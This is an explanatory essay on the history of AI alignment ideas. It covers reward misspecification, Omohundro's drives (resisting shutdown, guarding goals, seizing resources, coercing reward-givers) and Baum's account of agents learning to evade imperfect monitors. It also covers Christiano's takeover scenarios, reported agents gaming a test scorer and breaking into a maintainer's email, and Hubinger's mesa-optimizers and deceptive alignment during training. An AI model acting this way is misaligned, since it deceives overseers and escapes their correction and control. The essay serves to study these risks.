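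Evidence on whether judging is easier than doing is more mixed. Most recent studies concern models that judge, so they apply more directly to the assistants in recursive reward modeling than to human users. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested an example from the 2018 paper. Small language models learned to accurately distinguish correct round trips through a network from incorrect ones, even though they could not produce a single correct trip themselves.

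*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, on popular benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, models were only about as accurate at checking an answer without a reference solution as at producing one, and that smaller models were worse at checking. This makes sense if the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem again.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures a related difficulty. Suppose a model tries each problem 100 times and gets at least one correct answer on 80 percent of the problems, but the checker picks out a correct one on only 60 percent. The 20-point gap consists of problems the model solved at least once but for which the checker failed to identify a correct answer.

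Judging a novel is different again, because there is no correct answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own even when they can't match it, but that this kind of quality is hard to measure objectively. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on creative tasks, argues that judging has an especially large advantage over writing in these tasks, because the writer has to be both good and original. It acknowledges that the judge's opinion is approximate, so selecting by it improves results on average but doesn't guarantee a good one.

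The assistants also had to make sure that an evaluation left nothing out, and untrained models seem worse at this than at judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined models that had to write out the set of acceptable answers with at most one example, and found that they silently omitted some. Having the same model check its own list didn't fix the omissions. Training or outside information can improve such checkers, but the finding weakens the hope that one agent will notice what another forgot.

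AI assistance helps human judges. In 2022, people found 50 percent more flaws with the help of a model's critiques, which made Leike more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, though the task wasn't hard for people to begin with. By 2026 he reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard, "fuzzy" tasks, despite working on them for much of the previous year. He also described current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

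In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He was more pessimistic about superintelligent systems, and did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping one under control.

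## From a wrong objective to a catastrophe, as argued up to 2018

OpenAI's racing boat did no harm outside its video game. The 2018 literature review by Everitt and colleagues describes the boat and adds that "analogous failures in AGIs could cause severe catastrophes". Most technical papers of the period were just as brief about how a wrong objective could lead to a catastrophe, if they mentioned it at all. They relied on arguments that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had published between 2008 and 2014.

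### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term *perverse instantiation* for a system achieving its stated goal in a way its programmers didn't foresee and would hate. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies retells one of his examples. The programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and imagine it telling jokes, but it could instead paralyze everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin.

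This is the same failure as in the boat race, but with a wider choice of actions. A weak system whose objective is to produce smiles can do little except tell jokes, so its programmers see nothing wrong with the objective. A much stronger system might find that surgery produces more smiles than jokes do.

Bostrom called such a failure *malignant* if it involves human extinction. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading guide to his book, people don't get a second try after a malignant failure, and one can happen only if the project first succeeds well enough to build an extraordinarily competent agent. Many other failed projects would produce an AI that doesn't do much.

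Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal, so even a highly intelligent system could pursue something as worthless as frozen smiles. Everitt and colleagues compare this to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. A system built to compute digits of π would use its intelligence to compute more digits, not to look for something more worthwhile to do. The thesis implies that good goals don't come automatically with intelligence, but we can't use it to predict which goals a real training process will produce.

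### A chess robot that won't switch off

A system with a silly goal is dangerous only if people can't stop it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain *drives*, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom and others later called the resulting aims *instrumental goals*, because they are useful for reaching almost any final goal.

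In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Like the coffee-fetching agent, it has a reason to resist being switched off. If it expects to win 1,000 more games, guarding its plug is worthwhile even if that takes the time it would need to play several hundred of them.

The same reasoning implies that the chess robot would have other drives. It would win more games with better software, so it has a reason to improve itself. It would win fewer chess games if someone changed its goal to checkers, so it has a reason to protect its goal. More computers and energy would also help it win, and its goal gives no weight to whoever loses them. Omohundro predicted that the robot would break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

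Forbidding all this may not work, because a capable system treats a barrier as a problem to solve. In the talk, Omohundro imagined giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code. The system might then build a separate program to do the computations it can't do itself.

The argument holds only under certain conditions. For the drive to protect a goal, Everitt and colleagues later listed three: the agent must use a model of the world to judge possible futures by its current goal, it must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its behavior, and the goal must not favor the change. Many learning agents of 2018 failed at least one. Q-learning, for example, assumes that the agent will always act optimally later, whatever happens to its program in the meantime.

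That was a good reason not to expect the agents of the time to do much to protect their goals. But an agent can also learn by trial and error to avoid being stopped, as A2C did in DeepMind's gridworlds.

### Coercing the people who supply the reward

Amodei and colleagues mentioned, under environmental embedding, that an agent might coerce the people who supply its reward. The argument for a catastrophe needs more steps in this case, because an agent that has taken control of its reward might seem harmless. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, counts its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number.

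But people who find a chess robot that doesn't play chess will probably reset it. A robot that plans ahead would therefore do better if it first made sure nobody could reach the register. Greater certainty would require more control over people. If a person supplies the reward by pressing a button, the robot has the same reason to control that person.

Omohundro thought that designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of events in the world, such as games won, instead of the number in the register. Everitt and colleagues agree that agents that plan with a model and a preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to hijacking their rewards. But they warn that an agent that learns its reward function while it works may have an incentive to steer its learning toward a function that is easy to satisfy. A reward written in advance will leave something out, but learning it from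 people instead gives the agent a reason to manipulate them.

### Proving the omitted-variable argument

Side effects become catastrophic in a different way, through the variables that an objective leaves out. Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system will often push these variables to extreme values.

Suppose a household robot divides $100 a week between food, f, and medicine, m, so that f + m ≤ 100. The owner's welfare is

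U = ln f + ln m.

With this formula, each extra dollar spent on food or medicine helps less than the one before, and having almost none of either one is a disaster. The robot's objective counts only food.

The robot will spend nothing on medicine. Suppose its plan left some money for medicine. Moving a small amount δ from medicine to food would keep the total within the budget and raise the plan's score, so no plan in which m is above zero can be the best one. The proof doesn't depend on how valuable medicine is to the owner, so it holds even if she will die without it.

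| Food | Medicine | Owner's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 7.4 |
| $50 | $50 | 7.8 |
| $90 | $10 | 6.8 |
| $99 | $1 | 4.6 |
| $99.99 | $0.01 | 0.0 |

If the robot starts with $20 for food, the owner's welfare rises at first, so a short trial would make the objective look good. The owner's welfare then falls without limit as spending on medicine approaches zero.

The proof relies on two features of the example: more food always raises the robot's score, and food competes with medicine for the same money. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious" in general, and that the outcome might be different if a variable only has to reach some ordinary value. For example, a robot that has to buy $50 worth of food can stop once it has bought that much.

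Omohundro's argument about competition for resources supports Russell's. A factory robot normally has nothing to do with a wheat field, but a robot that can always use more land and energy is in effect competing with everything else that needs them. Russell also made this connection. In AI Impacts' summary, he argues first that the system's goal may not match human values, and second that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources for the sake of its task.

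### When an incomplete objective must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later worked out when the harm in such examples has no limit. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, and her utility U rises whenever any of them increases. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible, and C also rises with every feature. The robot's proxy depends on only J of the features, where J < L.

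They proved that the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is *compact*.
- For every u, every such proxy and every feature it omits, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough.

A compact set is roughly one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The condition therefore means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

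The household budget meets this condition. If the owner instead valued a dollar of food and a dollar of medicine equally, however much she had of each, the robot could spend the entire $100 on food without making her worse off. The provision about how far a feature can fall also matters, because if the law guaranteed her at least $10 for medicine, her welfare could not drop below 6.8.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a sufficient condition. They defined the *sensitivity* of a feature as

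(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is how much utility the person gains from a feature per unit of resources it uses. The set is compact if three things hold. Each sensitivity never rises as its feature increases and eventually approaches zero, the features contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and every feature always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit. Food's sensitivity in the budget is 1/f, so at $20 an extra dollar adds about 0.05 to welfare, and at $90 it adds about 0.01.

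Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but they reward only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16. As it optimizes, it may pass through 5 for each, a total of 20, the highest possible. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, a total of about 14, which is worse than where it started.

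The theorem strongly supports Russell's point because it holds for any algorithm and any choice of proxy features. But it assumes that the robot keeps optimizing until it reaches the limit of what is possible. A recommendation system that runs for a year on one website never gets near that limit. So we can't infer from the theorem how soon the harm would arrive, or whether a real system would be powerful enough to cause it.

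### Which failures the agendas named

Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram of nine research agendas and listed 48 problems under them. Two of the agendas are from MIRI, and one each is from DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. A sixth is *Concrete Problems*. Everitt and colleagues inferred the other three from recent publications by the Australian National University, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

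The table groups these problems by the failure they describe. An agenda counts once in a row, however many of its problems belong there.

| Failure | Agendas, out of 9 | Problems counted |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues a wrong objective, or games or corrupts its reward | 8 | Value specification, validity, reward learning, reward gaming, reward or data corruption, side effects, impact measures, generalizable goals |
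| It resists correction or shutdown | 7 | Corrigibility, interruptibility, error tolerance, control, instrumental incentives |
| It does harm while learning or in unfamiliar conditions | 5 | Safe exploration, distributional shift, continual learning, ambiguity detection |
| It changes its own goals or program | 3 | Reliability, self-modification |
| An adversary attacks or misleads it | 3 | Security, secure enclaves, adversarial learning, adversaries |
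| People can't understand or judge its work | 3 | Informed oversight, scalable oversight, explainable decisions |
| Training gives it a goal of its own | 0 | None |

Some of these choices are debatable. "Validity", for example, could mean several things, and without it the top row would have seven agendas. The agendas also share some authors, so the eight are not independent opinions. Still, changing one or two labels would not alter the general pattern, in which wrong objectives ranked first and resistance to correction was a close second.

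Only *Concrete Problems* and Berkeley's agenda have nothing in the second row. The five problems in *Concrete Problems* therefore leave out the step that most often turns an accident into a catastrophe in the older arguments. This fits Amodei's tactic of working on failures that researchers could test at the time.

Everitt and colleagues also listed problems that had received less attention. A system may create *subagents*, such as copies of itself on other machines. If someone shuts down the original, the copies may not receive the shutdown command, and they may make more copies. Many copies of a system may also interact, so that it no longer makes sense to treat it as a single agent. Everitt and colleagues called such problems less obvious, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents that had found a way to exchange messages. The 2018 count therefore shows what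 researchers were thinking about, but it is a poor guide to which failures would happen.

### Wouldn't a clever system know what we meant?

Critics of the frozen smiles example objected that a system able to paralyze every face on Earth must understand people extremely well, so it would also understand that nobody wanted this. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea of an AI brilliant enough to take over the world that makes elementary mistakes about what people want. Pinker and Russell later debated on a Future of Life Institute podcast whether superintelligence threatens humanity.

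Language models have made this objection stronger. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that current systems first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. The 2014 stories seem to describe a system that learns to control the world before it learns about people.

The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfill it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now opens with a note denying that he or MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. According to the note, the complexity of those values matters because it affects what people would have to make a machine *want*.

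A con artist also understands what the victim wants, but applying this comparison to a machine requires a reason why training would produce a system that understands people's wishes and ignores them. Baum (2026) gives one in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, where an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

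Suppose the task is worth 10 points. An agent that follows the rule succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one that breaks it always succeeds. The monitor catches a quarter of the violations and deducts 20 points for each one it catches. Following the rule therefore earns 4 points on average, while breaking it earns 10 points minus an average penalty of 5, or 5 points. Training favors breaking the rule, even if the agent could explain what the rule is for. If further training helps the agent evade the monitor, which then catches only one violation in ten, breaking the rule earns 8 points on average and the agent becomes less safe.

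A better monitor would help, because breaking the rule would earn the agent nothing if the monitor caught half of the violations. Baum thinks improving the monitor leads to a contest between agent and monitor in which even one loss by the monitor may be disastrous for people. Separate training in good behavior may not be enough either, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

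This is an analysis of incentives, so we can't use it to estimate how often real training works out this way. It is still an answer to the critics' main point, because the training signal depends on what the monitor detects, and an agent's understanding of the rule affects its reward only by changing its behavior.

The critics are right, however, that if a system already understands what people mean, designers don't have to write all their values into a reward function. They can try to train the system to act on that understanding, which is probably much easier than the task Bostrom's readers had in mind. They still need a way to tell whether the training worked.

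### Would people fix the mistake in time?

Another objection is that engineers watch how a system behaves and correct its objective when it goes wrong. OpenAI's boat and many of the evolved creatures misbehaved only until somebody noticed, and in the 2018 Atari experiments continued feedback fixed most of the reward model's errors. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to fix products that annoy their customers.

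Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this objection precise with a model in which the robot's owner checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. In the household budget example, with $20 for food and $80 for medicine, an extra dollar for food is worth four times as much as one for medicine, so the owner rewards spending on food. She switches the robot off when it reaches $50 for each. She has gained from an objective that would have been disastrous if she had let the robot keep pursuing it.

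They proved that this works in general for small enough steps, given two assumptions. The person has to reward the features she currently cares about most, and the robot must not waste resources, meaning it gives up an omitted feature only to gain something it is rewarded for. Without the second assumption, the robot might destroy a lot of medicine to gain a crumb of food, and the best the person can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching it off at once.

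The two most important further conditions are that the robot does not change the world faster than the person can react, and that it does not interfere with her ability to change its objective. Omohundro's drives are a reason to doubt the second, because they lead an agent to protect its goal from people who want to change it. The off-switch game described an agent that would accept correction, but only while it was uncertain of its goal and trusted the person's judgment.

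The owner also has to notice that the medicine is running low. In the model, she sees the whole state of the world at each interval, but people who supervise a complicated system see reports about it, which the system itself may have produced.

Trial and error is therefore a good answer for slow systems that people understand and can switch off, and nearly every system in the period's experiments was of this kind. It doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, which was about a system that doesn't meet these conditions.

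### Does a capable system need a goal?

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell all assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent that plans to reach a goal. The engineer Eric Drexler disputed this. In a 2017 communication reported by Everitt and colleagues, he argued that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research and development until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, even though no part of it was an agent. Drexler expanded the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a wide range of AI services that each perform a bounded task. Even a very capable translation service, for example, would have no reason to acquire resources such as a power station.

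Omohundro argued that systems would become goal-seeking anyway. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such waste must behave as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies until they behaved this way.

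In December 2018, Rohin Shah pointed out that the theorem proves much less than it seems to, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to every other history. Yet this robot doesn't acquire resources or resist being unplugged. So the theorem can't show that intelligent systems will have Omohundro's drives. That conclusion needs a further premise about the systems' goals, for example that the goals concern the distant state of the world.

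Shah's argument against the claim that the drives follow from rationality alone seems correct. Researchers had also proposed designs that might avoid these drives. Christiano suggested in 2014 that an agent could choose each action by how highly a person would rate it, instead of trying to bring about some result.

The main reply to Drexler concerned incentives. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen, who worried that people would find agents too useful to resist. An AI can help more when it is given more tasks, and competing organizations would each be tempted to hand over more than the others. A collection of specialized tools might also behave like an agent even if no single tool did.

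By 2026 the reply about incentives looked right. Companies were training and selling agents for long tasks, and in the Hugging Face incident such agents spent days trying to fool a test's scorer. It is less clear whether these agents have the kind of lasting goals Omohundro described, because a high score on one test is a fairly narrow aim.

### Getting what you measure

The older arguments involve one superhuman agent and a sudden disaster. In March 2019, Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* described a slower way to lose control that requires neither. Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. For example, you can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but that method won't help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded.

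Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier, which widens the gap. People would apply it to proxies for what they care about, and the proxies would gradually diverge from their real goals. Police departments would aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and would eventually achieve this by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to do some good with the money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

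Christiano accepted that people would correct these problems for a while by improving the proxies. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need machine learning to make the corrections too, and that machine learning would again optimize for something easy to measure. This directly addresses the objection about trial and error, because the process meant to fix bad proxies would itself come to depend on proxies.

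There might never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would really get richer for some time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano conceded that much of this would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders. The essay gives no estimate of how fast this would happen. Its second half describes a more abrupt ending, in which some systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well until people can no longer recover from losing control of them.

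Christiano also wrote in the essay that the faster AI progressed, the more his expectations would resemble the familiar story of a sudden takeover, with the same basic problems occurring inside a laboratory. By November 2026 he thought progress was very fast. In lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

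In his interview with Patel the same month, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These figures are one expert's judgment, and they depend heavily on his estimate that developers had a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down.

He argues that the cause is training that rewards high scores instead of real help, which is recognizably the explanation from 2019. His example is the safety test in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code. Field reports that the agent in that test also broke into the email of the software's maintainer.

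The 2019 essay warned that a system seeking influence would game whatever test people used to check that it was well behaved. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano described a related problem in existing systems. He said they can recognize that someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

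## The arrival of learned optimization and what it changed

*What failure looks like* ends with AI systems that behave well until people can no longer stop them. Such systems could arise even if nobody made a mistake in the reward, because training searches for a program that scores well, and a planner with its own goal may score well. People had discussed this possibility for years before 2019, mostly on web forums and under the name "optimization daemons".

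### Daemons before 2018

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a mailing list, where Wei Dai raised it on December 31, 2003. The standard reference was a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website that explained concepts in AI alignment. It dates from 2015 or 2016. (MIRI later cited it as a 2015 work, while the wiki says it probably appeared in 2016.)

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* begins with natural selection, which favored DNA that copied itself and eventually produced brains that could plan. At first, pursuing those brains' goals usually led to reproduction. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and their goals no longer led reliably to more copies of their DNA. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that emerges like this a *daemon* of the process that produced it. An AI might develop the same problem if it heavily optimized one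 of its own internal parts.

Wherever a system is under such pressure, Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold, none of which involves writing a better objective. The pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, as seemed true of every system at the time, or the set of possible solutions could be too limited to contain one. The AI could also understand the problem well enough to avoid it, or it could create only subagents that share its goals and safety features.

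Christiano described a stranger version in November 2016, involving the *universal prior*, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible computer program. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It discards programs that don't fit the data so far and predicts with the rest.

Suppose people use this method to predict what a camera will record, and make important decisions based on the predictions. One program that fits the data describes the laws of physics and then locates the camera. The location takes many bits to describe, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. A second program describes a different universe, where intelligent beings have worked out that somebody may be using this method. These beings reproduce the camera's data until a prediction matters, then alter the prediction to suit themselves.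 If the first program takes 1,000 bits and the second takes 990, the second has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight.

*Some problems with making induction benign*, which followed conversations with people including Christiano, soon took up the argument. Xu (2020) later explained it with more examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The page *malign prior arguments* lists a July 2018 post by Vladimir Mikulik, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization.

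The argument has never been settled. Critics doubt that the manipulative programs would outweigh the honest ones. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take it more seriously, partly because the universal prior doesn't account for being computed inside the world it predicts, but still had many reservations. Nobody can run every possible program, so we can learn little about neural networks from the argument. But it does show that a predictor with a perfect record can be unsafe to rely on, even if nobody chose the wrong measure of accuracy.

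### From ideal predictors to trained models, 2018

In February 2018, Christiano applied the worry to ordinary machine learning. A system that does well on average may still fail catastrophically on some rare input, and Christiano was most concerned about *malign* failures, in which the system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. Christiano called the difficulty of preventing rare disasters one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might be impossible, given an "unlucky empirical situation". As LessWrong Wiki points out, that phrase linked to Arbital's page on daemons.

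Christiano considered several remedies. In *adversarial training*, a second system searches for inputs that make the first one fail, and developers train on what it finds. But if the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the search finds 15 failures in a day and only 23 in a year. Another remedy, *verification*, means proving that no input causes a disaster, but it requires a precise description of a disaster.

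The remaining option is to look inside the model. Christiano imagined aliens who use human evolution to produce a mathematician. The aliens test people on math problems, and the people always solve them faithfully. If the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might find that people solve the problems only because they think they will die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

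Rohin Shah found all three remedies hard to scale up and doubted that any could give a real guarantee. But the framing lasted, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which describes Hubinger's research agenda after the 2019 paper, adopts Christiano's idea that a model is good enough if it earns a high average reward and always behaves acceptably.

Later that spring, Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. Christiano thought it probably couldn't, because a daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its purposes, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. This is hard to prove because a daemon's workings might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could remove the unnecessary part. Christiano didn't consider the question very important in itself, since real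 training doesn't select for the smallest circuit, but hoped that answering it would clarify what a daemon is.

In November 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* brought the idea into MIRI's theory of agents. It was part of *Embedded Agency*, whose full text on MIRI's site warns of "adversaries not just in the external environment, but inside the agent as well". An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs, but that part shouldn't care about stairs at the expense of the house. Designers can perhaps ensure this for parts they build themselves. But when they don't know how to solve a problem and have to search for a program that can, the program they find may be an optimizer with a goal nobody chose.

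The commenter nostalgebraist objected that engineers routinely handle mismatched objectives in components. One of nostalgebraist's models could only choose which items to show a user, so little could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it. David Manheim replied that the mismatch remains however clever the component is, because nobody can give it the whole goal. Both points are sound, but nostalgebraist's has become less reassuring as developers have given models more to do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, could run programs and attack other companies' computers.

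### Base and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gathered these discussions into one framework in June 2019. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because they thought it made the optimizer sound too much like a person. They called the training process the *base optimizer* and its goal the *base objective*. A trained model that is itself an optimizer is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word they used as the opposite of "meta"), and its goal is the *mesa-objective*. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said the distinction between the base objective and the mesa-objective was one of the main ones in the paper.

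A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that searches for ways to reach its goal, as the rug-scrubbing robot did when it planned its routes. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

The paper's main analogy is again evolution, which serves as the base optimizer. Plants mostly follow rules that evolution selected in advance, while human brains make plans in pursuit of goals such as food and company. People can therefore do things without precedent in evolution, such as building computers, and things that score badly on evolution's objective, such as deciding not to have children. The analogy shows that a search for one objective can produce an optimizer that pursues a different one. But it is little evidence of how often this will happen in machine learning, and Hubinger and colleagues didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

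Why would training produce a planner at all? For tic-tac-toe it has no need to, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. A planner is more useful when situations vary so much that no fixed set of rules covers them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a rough model. They measured optimization in bits, each of which cuts the remaining options in half. Training has P bits to spend on N different situations, and it costs f(x) bits to build a model that can contribute x bits of its own in each one. The best x maximizes

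(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The first term is the tuning that training can provide for each situation, and the second is what the trained model works out for itself. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and the model's own planning supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and planning supplies 50 of 125 bits. The authors acknowledged that many of the assumptions behind this calculation are questionable, but it seems reasonable that a planner becomes more useful as the work becomes more varied. As one precaution, they suggested training separate systems for restricted tasks, as in Drexler's proposal for AI services.

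### The red door

A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its goal agrees with the base objective both on the training data and in new situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on the training data. The paper's example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze.

Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 mazes and earns 1 point each time it reaches the door, which is what its designers want. Every door happens to be red. An agent that plans routes to doors and one that plans routes to red things would each earn 1,000 points. In the next maze, the door is blue and there is a red box in a corner. The second agent takes an efficient route to the box. As with the vacuum that scrubbed a clean rug, the reward is still correct, but training is over and the agent now chooses its route by its own goal.

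If ten of the training doors had been blue, the second agent would have earned up to 10 points less, and training would have tended to favor the first. Varied training therefore helps if the designers think to vary the color, but they would also have to think of everything else the doors had in common. They still face the old difficulty of listing everything that matters, now in the training data instead of the reward.

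In symbols, let θ stand for the network's adjustable numbers. Training looks for

θ* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The network picks the policy π_θ that is best by its own objective, O_mesa, and training scores that policy by the base objective, O_base. Training never compares the two objectives directly, so two networks that behave identically in training get the same score even if their objectives differ. Even a perfect reward would therefore not ensure that the network's own objective matches it.

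Data that shows what earns reward may still not determine which objective an agent learns. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the agent earns reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent with the objective of lighting the lamp and one with the objective of pressing the button will both press the button as often as they can, so training has no basis for choosing between them.

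Training may also favor the wrong goal because pursuing a proxy often takes less computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child deciding whether to avoid stubbing a toe would have to work out how the injury might affect its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can decide much faster. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a penalty on computing time might therefore make training less likely to produce planners, but make any it did produce more likely to pursue proxies.

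The paper describes several cleaning robots with proxy goals. One wants to sweep dusty floors, so it will scatter dust and sweep it up again if it gets the chance. It behaves almost the same way as the vacuum whose designer rewarded it for sucking up dirt. But here the designer could have rewarded clean floors, and the robot would still have learned the wrong goal if scattering dust was impossible in training. Another robot wants to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed, so it will clean worse once it learns more physics.

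### Deceptive alignment

A pseudo-aligned agent that keeps training may eventually learn what the base objective is. Training might then change the agent's goal to match, or the agent might treat the base objective as a fact about its situation and satisfy it only to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues called the second outcome *deceptive alignment*.

In the paper's example, an agent makes five runs through a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The first two runs are training. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its objective to reaching A.

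| The agent's plan | Times it reaches B |
|---|---|
| Go to B from the start | 1 |
| Go to A twice, then to B | 3 |

The second plan is better by the agent's own standard, and during training it looks exactly like good behavior. Hiding when training ends may not help. If the agent can't tell which run it is in, it can choose B at random half the time. It reaches B 1.125 times on average, which is slightly better than always choosing B.

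Deceptive alignment requires three things of the agent. Its goal must extend beyond the current round of training. It must understand that training selects it for some objective and have an idea of what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of being changed to end eventually. A chess program whose goal covers only the current game fails the first condition, so it has no reason to hide anything.

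Once an agent cooperates fully, its real goal no longer affects what it does in training, so training has almost nothing to act on and the goal may stay as it is. The paper also gives reasons deception might not develop, such as the extra computation needed to watch for opportunities. Its authors called the work speculative and ran no experiments. They were sure that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

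### Which of the older categories fit

*Distributional shift*, from the 2016 agenda, describes when the red-door agent fails, since it fails once the door is blue. But the remedies proposed then were for systems that are overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and the agent in the maze can still navigate well. A deceptive agent may also look for any difference between training and use, including ones too subtle for people to notice. One example in the paper is the solution to a factoring problem that is too hard to compute during training. Caution about unfamiliar inputs doesn't help if the agent recognizes the change and takes advantage of it.

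The *reward-result gap* of 2018 fits better, but it depends on the objective an observer would infer from the agent's behavior. In the first two runs on the grid, an observer would infer that the agent's objective is A and find no gap. DeepMind's *revealed specification* also depends on behavior, so it has the same limitation. The 2019 paper separates the objective a system appears to pursue from the one it uses internally.

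The paper calls deceptive alignment an instance of adversarial failure in the Goodhart taxonomy, with training performance as the measure and the model as the adversary. Garrabrant's 2017 example of the treacherous turn had already included most of the idea, but it didn't explain how ordinary training could produce the adversary.

The categories researchers used from 2016 to 2018 covered most of these failures, but would have led them to run the wrong tests. A researcher who saw the problem as distributional shift would try the agent in new mazes. That would expose the agent that pursues red things but might miss one that detects it is being tested.

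### Does the division help?

The 2019 paper calls outer alignment "the traditional problem", which is roughly right for the best-known papers of 2016 to 2018 but less fair to the people who wrote them. Christiano, for example, helped write both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and was also writing about daemons in those years. Work on outer alignment and work on daemons appeared in different places, partly because researchers could run experiments on outer alignment.

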